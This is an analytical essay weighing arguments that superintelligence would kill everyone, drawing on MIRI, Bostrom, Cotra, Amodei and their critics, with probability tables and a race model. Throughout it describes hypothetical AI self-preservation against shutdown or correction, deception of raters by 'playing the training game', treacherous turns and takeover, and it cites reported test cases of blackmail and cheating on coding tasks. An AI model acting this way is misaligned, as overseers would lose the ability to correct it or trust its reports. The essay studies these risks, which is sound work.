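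Training may not give an AI the goals its developers intended, because it only adjusts a network until its behavior scores well, and many different goals could produce the same behavior during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favored human ancestors who passed on more of their genes, yet people came to want things that used to go along with that, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than as many copies of their genes as possible. MIRI calls such things proxies. A taste for sugar was a good guide to nutrition until people gained enough control over their surroundings to make junk food and calorie-free sweeteners. In a similar example from AI Frontiers, an AI that learned to seek signs of human approval might drug people into expressing happiness once it had the power.

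MIRI separates the problem of choosing a safe goal for an AI from the problem of getting any chosen goal into it. MIRI considers the second problem more basic, and believes developers have not yet solved it.

People could live with a few wrong goals in an AI if they could correct them later. But an AI is less likely to achieve its goal if people switch it off or give it a different one, so a sufficiently capable AI has a reason to prevent both, even without an instinct for survival. It also has a reason to gather power and resources, which help with almost any goal, although theorists dispute how far this can be proved. MIRI adds that developers who penalize suspicious reasoning during training may teach a model to conceal it. Feedback from human raters also fails once the AI proposes plans that the raters can't evaluate.

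The next step in the argument is that the AI would win. As a lower limit on what superintelligence could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than people, so that they do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, so it expects such an AI to favor tiny machines or engineered microbes, which work and multiply quickly. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker. An AI could also hide its abilities until it was ready and prepare several attacks, only one of which would have to succeed. MIRI expects it to kill everyone because it would use up the resources people need, remove possible rivals, or heat and pollute the planet through construction.

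Finally, nobody gets a second try, because a failure that kills everyone leaves no one to learn from it. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all the danger comes from this. He believes people would work out alignment within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts, because engineers learn from failures. Testing weaker systems helps less than it seems to, because the behavior of a system with no real chance of taking over is little guide to what it would do with one. An AI with hidden aims could behave well until it had that chance.

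Yudkowsky also roughly estimates how many problems such testing would miss. Deliberate deception of developers is one of the problems that should appear as AI becomes more capable. With no other information, one might guess that it appears about halfway through the list, which would leave half the problems to appear only after AI systems can hide things. MIRI points to models from 2024 that already tried to deceive their testers and did it badly. Researchers can study such early, clumsy deception safely, but by Yudkowsky's reasoning it would also mean that about half of the problems are still to come.

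### Four subclaims

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, set out the book's argument in the format of a safety case, a structured argument that engineers use to show a system is safe enough to use. They chose the book as an extreme case for testing a method of checking whether decision-makers understand the arguments they rely on. They divide its argument into four subclaims, all of which must be true for it to hold. The last two columns of the table add to their analysis by showing which subclaims rest on present methods and which support the word "everyone".

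| Subclaim | What it asserts | Rests on present methods? | Supports "everyone"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Current techniques can produce superintelligence | Yes | No |
| Unaligned | Nobody can specify or inspect the goals that training produces, AI will tend to seek power, and mere indifference to people is enough to kill them | Yes, for the part about training | Yes, for the part about indifference |
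| Overpowers | A misaligned superintelligence gains a decisive advantage and escapes containment | No | No, it supports only loss of control |
| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and the AI hides its misalignment until it has control | Partly, since hiding is easier in a system nobody can inspect | No, it takes the lethality for granted |

The conditional claim doesn't strictly need the premise "reachable", because it already supposes that somebody has built superintelligence with current techniques. Someone who was 90% sure of each of the other three premises, and considered them independent, would be only about 73% sure that all three were true.

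The claim that everyone would die has little support. Barrett and colleagues state the overall conclusion as "civilisational catastrophe", which people could survive. Extinction requires the further premise that an indifferent AI would leave nobody alive. An AI could be misaligned, overpowering and impossible to remove, yet the book's sentence would be false if the AI preserved a few thousand people out of curiosity.

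The condition about present methods matters mostly because it affects whether a superintelligence would be unaligned. A hostile superintelligence would be just as hard to defeat if its developers had written every line of it by hand. Better methods would help mainly by making hostility less likely, or easier to detect in time.

Barrett and colleagues also ask which simplifications in the argument are true enough to rely on. They accept that AI has become more capable with more computing power and data, but question whether this will continue up to superintelligence. They accept that nobody can list all of a trained model's goals, but want more theory before assuming that this will remain true. They suspect that it would be hard to answer every significant objection to the argument. They add that the case for the book's proposed treaty depends on two more claims, that a treaty is the best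 way to prevent catastrophe and that governments must act now. They think Yudkowsky and Soares argue for these far less fully.

### Missing evidence and unfalsifiability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book's case rests on parables. They work at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate human labor, and they open their essay by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They say the chapter on why AI would be misaligned contains long fictional scenes and effectively no empirical research. They want the theory to make a falsifiable prediction about weaker systems, and don't ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

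The closest thing they found to such evidence is a list of six cases in the book's online supplement. The list includes a model that blackmailed people in a test, models that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases are what one would expect if training gives AI "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that the cases are all distinctly human, since people blackmail and cheat, and the chatbot named itself after a person.

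That is a good objection to the word "alien", but it offers limited comfort, because a superintelligence with the drives of a human tyrant would also be extremely dangerous. Tyrants usually want people to rule, though, so if AI drives do turn out human-like, this would probably weaken the conclusion that everyone dies more than any other.

Barnett and colleagues also point out that such behavior is rare, and that millions of people use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behavior is weak evidence because developers trained the models until they produced it. Barnett and colleagues compare this reply to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The coworker could have many motives, but nobody has a specific reason to suspect murder.

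The comparison is not quite fair. People know a lot about human motives from other people and from themselves, and nobody adjusted the coworker's brain millions of times to make it produce cookies. But Barnett and colleagues are right that bad behavior can't count for the theory unless good behavior counts at least slightly against it. Suppose someone gives the alien-drives theory a 50% chance, and expects serious misbehavior from 30% of models if it is true and from 10% if it is false. Seeing one misbehaving model should raise the 50% to 75%, while seeing one well-behaved model instead should lower it to about 44%. If each model is independent evidence, five well-behaved ones outweigh one that misbehaves. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that good behavior is almost equally likely whether or not the theory is true, so each instance is weak evidence, but they can't count the six cases and treat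 good behavior as no evidence.

### The dispute over evolution

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each number in the network would affect its score, then adjusts all the numbers to improve that score. Natural selection can't adjust a brain this way. It changes genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. On this account, evolution missed its target because it controlled behavior so indirectly.

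They find a closer parallel in human learning, which changes the brain's connections directly. A child raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably think so too. They think people mostly do get what they train for.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Looking like a good friend helped people's ancestors survive, but the genome had no room for complete instructions for faking friendship, so making people who really care about their friends was a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it needs that solution less. They argue that a network can learn to talk like a friend without being one,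 just as it can predict what drunk people say without being drunk.

This reply gives up much of the original analogy. If the small genome explains why people are sincerely friendly, then the human case is a poor guide to a process without that limit. Yudkowsky and Soares even say that evolution would almost certainly produce different results if it ran again from the stage of jellyfish. That supports the view that nobody can predict an AI's goals very well, but they conclude that the goals will almost certainly be bad for people. This stronger conclusion requires nearly all the goals that training might produce to be deadly. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which lose. But training isn't a random draw, because developers choose the data and the feedback. Experiments so far have given mixed results on how strongly those choices shape a model's goals.

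### One try or many

Another disagreement is about whether people can learn to control superintelligence by controlling weaker AI first. Barnett and colleagues see a long range of power between a helpless program and one that could take over the world. They place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't easily wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through that range too, and that people will see problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Kraus likewise asks why there should be a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that nobody can stop.

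Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who raise dragons and hope to enslave them. In the story, the mature dragons will "look at each other and nod and then roast you", whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

Even if progress is gradual, at some point an AI will be able to defeat humanity for the first time, and every earlier test will have involved an AI that couldn't. But people often face situations they couldn't fully test in advance, and whether they succeed depends on how much the new situation differs from the old ones in ways that matter. An honest AI that makes mistakes will probably make similar ones while it is weaker, when people can fix them. An AI that behaves well only until it can win will pass the tests meant to catch it. So the strength of this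 part of the argument depends mostly on whether training produces AI that strategically deceives people, and on whether they can detect the deception while the AI is still bad at it.

### Three unsettled questions

Kraus thinks the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before superhuman AI exists.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the difficulty of alignment to that of building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where small errors can be disastrous. Kraus replies that other comparisons are possible. Nuclear weapons, for example, developed from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of superintelligence have so far been comparatively harmless chatbots. Kraus also finds it hard to rule out that near-future AI systems could help solve alignment while being safe enough to use. Yudkowsky and Soares answer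 that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. The second claim would be a serious obstacle if true, but Kraus considers it rather bold, and people can often check an answer they could not have found.

Kraus's doubts about whether AI would win come from the book's story, in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. People could strengthen each obstacle that Sable overcomes, such as the security of AI companies and biology labs. Cheap AI models could watch more powerful ones for signs of malice. By then, billions of other capable AI agents might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to side with one another, because nobody would know how to keep them loyal to people. On this view, the "overpowers" subclaim depends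 partly on the "unaligned" one, so progress on alignment could weaken both. Better security would help most against an AI only moderately smarter than people, but the book's claim is about one that is far smarter.

Kraus thinks the story portrays society as oblivious to the coming disaster. Sable's developers run no real safety tests, governments have passed no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world whose AI has reached Sable's level. Job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism could alarm the public before superintelligence arrives and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that humanity handles shocks badly, a sweeping claim that Kraus thinks would need a separate book to assess.

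Only the first two questions bear directly on the conditional claim. The third is mostly about whether the claim's conditions will still hold when somebody builds superintelligence. If alarming incidents lead to decades of research under a treaty, "the present understanding of AI" will no longer describe what the builders know.

### What counts as a present method

There is no agreement on which methods the phrase "anything remotely like current techniques" covers. ChatGPT did not exist when Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, and by the time the book came out, companies were training models to reason at length before answering. He kept nearly the same wording throughout, so he evidently considers these changes small.

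His story about the textbook makes the boundary harder to draw. *AGI Ruin* gives the ReLU as an example of the simple ideas the textbook might contain. The ReLU is a formula used in neural networks in place of a more fragile one. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, and it made large networks much easier to train. But a network with ReLUs is still a neural network trained on data. If safety depended on a change of that size, the methods used to build the first survivable superintelligence might look very much like current ones to anyone but a specialist.

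The claim risks being circular. If somebody built a superintelligence and people survived, a defender of the claim could always say that the method must have been different enough from today's. The claim could then never be false, and developers would learn from it only that methods that don't work will fail.

Stating the boundary in advance would avoid this, and MIRI's argument suggests where to put it. MIRI objects that developers can't give a system particular inner properties or verify that it has them, and that they have no theory connecting an AI's behavior in training with what it would do given a real chance to seize power. By that standard, a method stops being "current" once developers have these abilities and such a theory. More feedback, more testing and better monitoring would still count as current, so the claim implies that no amount of them will be enough. Barnett and colleagues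 think such steady improvement can work, so the two sides disagree about something definite.

Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes seem to go further. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Taken literally, this covers every training method, including those nobody has invented yet. Barrett and colleagues read the argument more narrowly and treat alternative training techniques, such as those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, as outside it. On their reading, a company could avoid the predicted outcome by finding a better way to train its models, whereas on the literal reading it would have to build AI without training it.

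## The claim that catastrophe happens unless something is done

Some writers who call catastrophe the default state their assumptions. MIRI assumes that governments do not halt AI development. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a Cold Takes blog post, explains "by default" as "in the absence of specific countermeasures" and limits the claim to powerful AI that today's development methods produce directly. Many others use the phrase without explaining it, so it could mean at least four things.

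### Four meanings of "by default"

"By default" sometimes means that something is true of most possible goals or designs. That alone doesn't make it likely to be true of the systems people build. Of the 10,000 possible four-digit codes, 9,999 fail to open a given lock, but its owner opens it every time because the owner doesn't pick a code at random.

"By default" can also mean what happens if nobody acts, or what happens with the effort people will probably make anyway. Milk left on a hot stove will boil over, but if a cook is standing there, it will probably be fine.

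Finally, a default can be a presumption, which people reason from until they have reason to give it up. A court presumes a defendant is innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, whatever share of defendants are guilty.

| Meaning of "default" | What the claim says about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| True of most possibilities | Most goals an AI could have would lead it to harm people | Many possible goals give it no reason to |
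| What happens if nobody acts | Catastrophe follows if nobody works on safety | Powerful AI would be safe without such work |
| What happens with the expected effort | Catastrophe follows despite the safety work people will probably do | That work will probably be enough |
| A presumption | People should expect catastrophe until they have good reason not to | Any such reason |

The difference matters for policy. If catastrophe would follow only without safety work, companies and governments mainly need to do the work they already plan. If it would follow despite that work, they need to do something else.

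### From most possible goals to catastrophe

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that power helps with a very wide range of goals, so agents with most possible final goals would have a "default tendency" to seek it, at least if they choose sensible means to their ends. But developers choose how an AI is trained, so its goals are not a random draw from all possible goals, and the argument needs two more premises.

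One premise is that developers would find it hard to be very confident, before they release an AI, that training had removed any tendency to value power. Tarsney derives this from the difficulty of alignment and from the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The other premise is that an AI with superhuman abilities that valued power would pose catastrophic risks.

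Together these premises support the conclusion that building such AI is dangerous. They don't show that catastrophe is likely, because being unable to rule out a tendency is different from expecting it. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the argument deserves, mainly because it's unclear whether alignment will be hard. He cites philosophers who argue that agents built around language models are easier to align than agents trained purely by reward. If they are right, we can learn little about the AI that companies actually build from the share of possible goals that are dangerous.

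### A presumption that new facts can defeat

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter published a logic for reasoning with presumptions. Its rules have three parts, as in the standard example of a bird called Tweety:

bird(Tweety) : flies(Tweety) / flies(Tweety)

The part before the colon is what a reasoner must already know, here that Tweety is a bird. The part between the colon and the slash must be consistent with everything else the reasoner knows. If it is, the reasoner may conclude what comes after the slash, that Tweety flies. A reasoner who then learns that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins can't fly, must withdraw the conclusion. Tweety is still a bird and the rule hasn't changed, but the rule no longer applies.

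Let B again stand for "somebody builds superintelligence" and D for "everyone dies". A pessimist's presumption is then B : D / D. Suppose the pessimist learns that the builders have proved their system harmless. D is then inconsistent with what the pessimist knows, so the rule no longer supports concluding D. By contrast, D follows from the necessity claim □(B → D) together with B, whatever other facts are added. If somebody built superintelligence and people survived, that would refute the necessity claim but not the presumption, which allows exceptions.

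An optimist can adopt the opposite rule, B : not-D / not-D, perhaps because humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far. When both rules apply, Reiter's logic permits either conclusion, but not both together, and provides no basis for preferring one. Arguments about the burden of proof often stall here because each side treats uncertainty about AI as support for its own presumption. To settle the disagreement, they need evidence about whether building superintelligence is more like building another bridge, which usually goes well, or launching the first rocket of a new design, which often doesn't.

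### Bostrom's chapter on doom

In "Is the default outcome doom?", the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also argues that most final goals would give an AI reason to acquire resources, which include the atoms in people's bodies and the things people need to live. He concludes that the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone.

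That conclusion is about what could happen. Bostrom argues that testing an AI before release may not reveal the danger, and he illustrates this with a story from his book that *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints. In the story, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but the accidents become rarer as the software improves, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a general AI in an isolated environment and release it because it behaves better as its intelligence increases. Once it is strong enough, it attacks "without warning or provocation", which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

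The AI need not have planned its betrayal from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time it does so by giving good answers and earning money. Eventually it becomes smart enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. Early tests would have found no hidden plan, because the AI had not yet formed one.

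In Bostrom's story, people make the effort one would expect. They investigate accidents, build better systems and test the general AI carefully, but disaster still happens. A story can show that such a disaster is possible, but not that it is the usual result.

The treacherous turn also makes the presumption of doom very hard to rebut. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, no behavioral test could show that an AI was safe. Other evidence still could, such as a reliable reading of the AI's goals from its internal workings. If no evidence could rebut the presumption, it would work like a claim that doom is inevitable.

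In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead treats the chance of catastrophe as falling as safety work proceeds, and asks how long it is worth delaying superintelligence to reduce that chance. On this view, the "default outcome" depends partly on when somebody launches superintelligence.

### A baseline spelled out

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes a baseline in much more detail. The subject is technology in general, and Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless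 the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even ones that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

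To show how the condition could lead to disaster, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. Governments might close physics departments, confiscate batteries and search homes, but the secret would still get out. Even in the optimistic version of this scenario, extortionists, nihilists or people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities.

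The default condition already includes police, courts, treaties and emergency bans, and the hypothesis is that these would not be enough to prevent catastrophe. A critic therefore can't refute it by pointing out that governments would respond.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says it does not imply that civilization is doomed. The world could restrict technology, narrow the range of human motives, police itself extremely effectively, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom expects little from the first two. The other two could together protect against most black balls, but they could also help a tyrant stay in power or leave the whole world under one bad government. Surveillance systems and treaties take years to set up, so waiting until a black ball appears could be too late.

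"Devastation" here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half lasting over a decade. Humanity could survive either. Bostrom mentions AI only as one of several possible black balls, so the hypothesis could be true even if AI were harmless. Anyone who uses it to argue that AI will cause extinction by default must also argue that AI is a black ball and that it would leave no survivors.

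### Cotra's three assumptions

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), makes a default claim about AI specifically. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future by speeding up science and technology. Cotra argues that misaligned AI would more likely than not take over if three assumptions all hold:

1. Companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity.
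2. Training large neural networks on many kinds of task, with rewards based mainly on human feedback, is enough to produce AI that can advance science by itself.
3. Companies make only a naive safety effort. They work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

Cotra considers the second assumption plausible but doesn't claim that the other two are true. They serve to isolate what would happen without better precautions.

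Cotra imagines a company, Magma, training a model called Alex. Human raters reward answers that look good to them, but they have biases and false beliefs. A model that understands how they think can therefore sometimes earn more reward by misleading them, a strategy Cotra calls "playing the training game". Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would earn more reward by keeping quiet.

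Magma could hire more thoughtful raters, make Alex explain its choices, set up situations that tempt it to lie, and penalize Alex for any misconduct discovered. Cotra expects such measures to eliminate most visible problems, including prejudiced speech and deleted codebases, until Alex passes every safety test. But each measure only changes which behavior earns the most reward. Thoughtful raters are harder to deceive, though successful deception still earns reward.

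Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies of Alex to do research. Technology soon advances faster than people can follow, and raters can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. Eventually the copies could get more reward by seizing control of the reward system than by pleasing anyone. If training had given Alex a goal other than reward, freedom from human control would probably help it achieve that goal too. If Magma caught and penalized an early attempt to seize control, Alex might mostly learn to wait for a better chance.

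Cotra calls the claim narrow and isn't confident that it is right. Cotra also doesn't think that takeover is inherently very hard to avoid. Possible countermeasures include giving feedback on a model's internal computation as well as its behavior, and using AI to help people supervise more capable AI. The argument also concludes only that AI would take over, which would not necessarily kill everyone.

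A forecast of takeover also has to include the chance that all three assumptions hold. They are linked, since Cotra expects racing to put the least cautious companies in front. If companies race in half of all futures, and safety effort is naive in 80% of those and 20% of the rest, then naive effort has a 50% chance overall. The chance of both is 40%, whereas multiplying the two overall figures would give 25%.

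Parts of the story were simplifications even in 2022. It describes a single giant training run and a sharp division between laboratory and deployment, whereas Cotra expected many successive models that learn from use, which is closer to what has happened. Companies have also begun to test models for blackmail and deception, so "naive" no longer quite describes their efforts. Cotra's argument implies that such tests won't be enough if developers respond to every failure only by penalizing it.

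### When ordinary safety work counts

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90% if nobody does any safety work, 20% with the work companies will probably do, and 5% with a much greater effort. Catastrophe is then the default if "default" means what happens when nobody acts, but not if it means what will probably happen. People who agree on all three numbers could therefore still disagree about whether catastrophe is the default.

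Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work, because most customers don't want a model that insults them or deletes their files. Cotra includes this work in the baseline and argues that it would fail to prevent a takeover, because it fixes the problems people can see but leaves models with an incentive to deceive them. Someone who thinks this work would prevent a takeover should reject Cotra's claim, but can still agree that AI would be disastrous without the work.

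The blogger whom Harms answers rejects claims of this kind, giving about a 70% chance that current training methods would avoid catastrophic misalignment. On this view, known as alignment by default, human feedback is part of the baseline and usually works. A model learns from human writing, and feedback then pushes it toward behavior people like, much as rewards and punishments can train a rat. The natural result is an AI that people like. Current models are mostly friendly, and the reasoning they write out before answering usually looks friendly too. The blogger also doubts that this training would produce the limitless goals that many takeover stories require.

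Cotra replies that feedback rewards whatever looks good to the raters. If deception increases reward in even a few training situations, a model that looks for those situations and deceives in them will get more reward than one that is always honest. If developers managed to remove all of those situations, both strategies would get the same reward, so training would not favor honesty. The comparison with a rat leaves this problem out, because a rat doesn't understand the experiment.

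Reward alone doesn't determine what a network learns. Honesty might be simpler to learn than selective deception, or a model might learn it early and keep it. Cotra accepts that a drive to help people would have earned reward early in training, which makes it more likely than a random goal, but notes that many other drives would have earned reward too. Cotra thinks it reckless to assume that training powerful enough to produce transformative AI will happen to favor honesty where dishonesty earns more reward. That is a good reason not to rely on alignment by default, but it is weaker evidence that alignment by default is improbable, which must be true if takeover is more likely than not.

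The answer could also differ between extinction and disempowerment, because an AI that had learned some concern for people might keep them alive without ever returning control to them.

### What to ask about a default claim

Anyone who meets a default claim can ask three things about it:

- **Baseline:** What do companies and governments do if nobody takes the countermeasure, and how much safety work does that include?
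- **Countermeasure:** What exactly would people have to do, by when, and what would it cost them?
- **Probabilities:** How likely is the outcome in the baseline, and how likely is it if people take the countermeasure?

| Claim | Baseline | Countermeasure | Outcome and its chance in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | No aggressive near-term policy response | Governments halt development | Extinction, above 90% |
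| Bostrom on vulnerable worlds | Technology advances in the semi-anarchic condition | Mainly far stronger policing and global governance | Devastation of civilization, "extremely likely" at some point |
| Cotra | Racing, training by human feedback that scales far, naive safety effort | Safer training methods and other specific precautions | AI takeover, more likely than not |

The last column alone does not support any countermeasure. If a treaty cut the chance of catastrophe only from 90% to 88%, catastrophe would be very likely without the treaty and almost as likely with it. The case for a countermeasure depends on how much it lowers the risk and what people give up for it.

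Bostrom argues in a 2026 paper that forgoing superintelligence is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it immediately would kill everyone with probability x, the launch raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the lifespan assumed, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

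This calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, and Bostrom leaves their interests to later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, classes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% threshold also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, while a countermeasure such as a pause would let people launch later at lower risk. When Bostrom adds that option to the model, a high initial risk often justifies a delay, typically of less than ten years. The delay is longer when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If safety work barely reduces an extreme risk, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

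## The claim that the outcome depends on racing and other conditions people can change

Some people take the danger of extinction from AI seriously but don't consider extinction inevitable or the default outcome. They think the risk depends on how people build AI, and especially on whether companies and countries race to build it first.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes this view in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He writes about what he calls powerful AI, which would outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

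### Amodei's middle position

According to Amodei, optimists think AI can't turn on people because developers train it to do what people ask. He rejects this because AI systems have already misbehaved in tests in ways their developers never intended. Pessimists hold the opposite position, that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. They argue that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and will then seek it in the real world at humanity's expense.

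He objects that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, neat theories about how AI will behave often turn out to be wrong. He particularly disputes the assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations from human writing, and later training seems mostly to select among these. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, instead of leaving it to use whatever means would work.

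Amodei accepts a weaker version of the pessimists' argument. He argues that models develop many strange behaviors, for many reasons, and that some of these will be coherent, persistent and destructive. An AI might learn from science fiction to rebel, for example, or decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals. The overall danger doesn't depend on any single scenario being right. He also doubts that good AIs would reliably restrain bad ones, because companies use similar training methods, which could all fail in the same way.

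This argument shows that catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely. Amodei denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". That denial is limited to theory, so someone could accept it and still expect misalignment because of experiments. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10–25%.

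He also rejects the claim that something will go wrong "by default", but doesn't say what he counts as the default. He thinks the odds are good if people "act decisively and carefully", which suggests that his default includes a lot of safety work. He doesn't argue that powerful AI would be safe without that work.

### Mowshowitz's reply

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's description of the pessimists a strawman. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence with a hundred different goals would be just as dangerous as one whose only goal was making paperclips. Mowshowitz adds that power would also be useful to an AI guided by virtues or rules, and he expects the psychological quirks of today's models to disappear as AI advances.

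Yudkowsky's point addresses only half of the objection, because Amodei also doubts that an AI would use every means that served its goals. A person can want many things that cost money and still not rob a bank. Mowshowitz allows that a rule-following AI might seek power only within its rules, so much depends on whether training can make an AI keep following them. His prediction that more advanced AI will lose this restraint needs separate evidence.

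Mowshowitz writes that it is "completely inevitable as a default" that some copies of powerful AI will become misaligned in ways that give them an advantage over other copies. This is a claim about what happens by default, since he goes on to say that people could still prevent a catastrophe by acting wisely. Amodei also thinks people have to act, so the two disagree mainly about how much they must do.

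They also start from different presumptions. Amodei thinks a credible risk is enough reason for companies to bear significant costs, but he wants stronger evidence before governments impose drastic rules. Mowshowitz quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof by asking for definitive proof that AI will destroy the world before changing course, which is a higher standard than Amodei actually sets.

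### A model of the race

Amodei expects commercial competition to make it increasingly hard for companies to concentrate on these dangers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI, which the paper assumes will be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

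Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the cost:

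*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would prefer that both be more careful, but neither gains by being more careful alone.

Disaster becomes more likely if every team knows every other team's capability. The strongest team then takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, because a close rival could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

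| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favoring kinds of research in which cutting corners gains little. But adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

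Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls a Race to the Top in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), tries to change how AI companies compete. He says that when new employees tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that when Anthropic is ahead, it also speeds up the whole field.

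The model can account for both effects. If a third team joins two hostile teams, and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. If the newcomer's example also halves how much speed every team loses by taking precautions, which is equivalent to doubling µ, the chance falls to 33% instead. The newcomer would have to reduce that loss by a third for every team to keep the chance at 50%.

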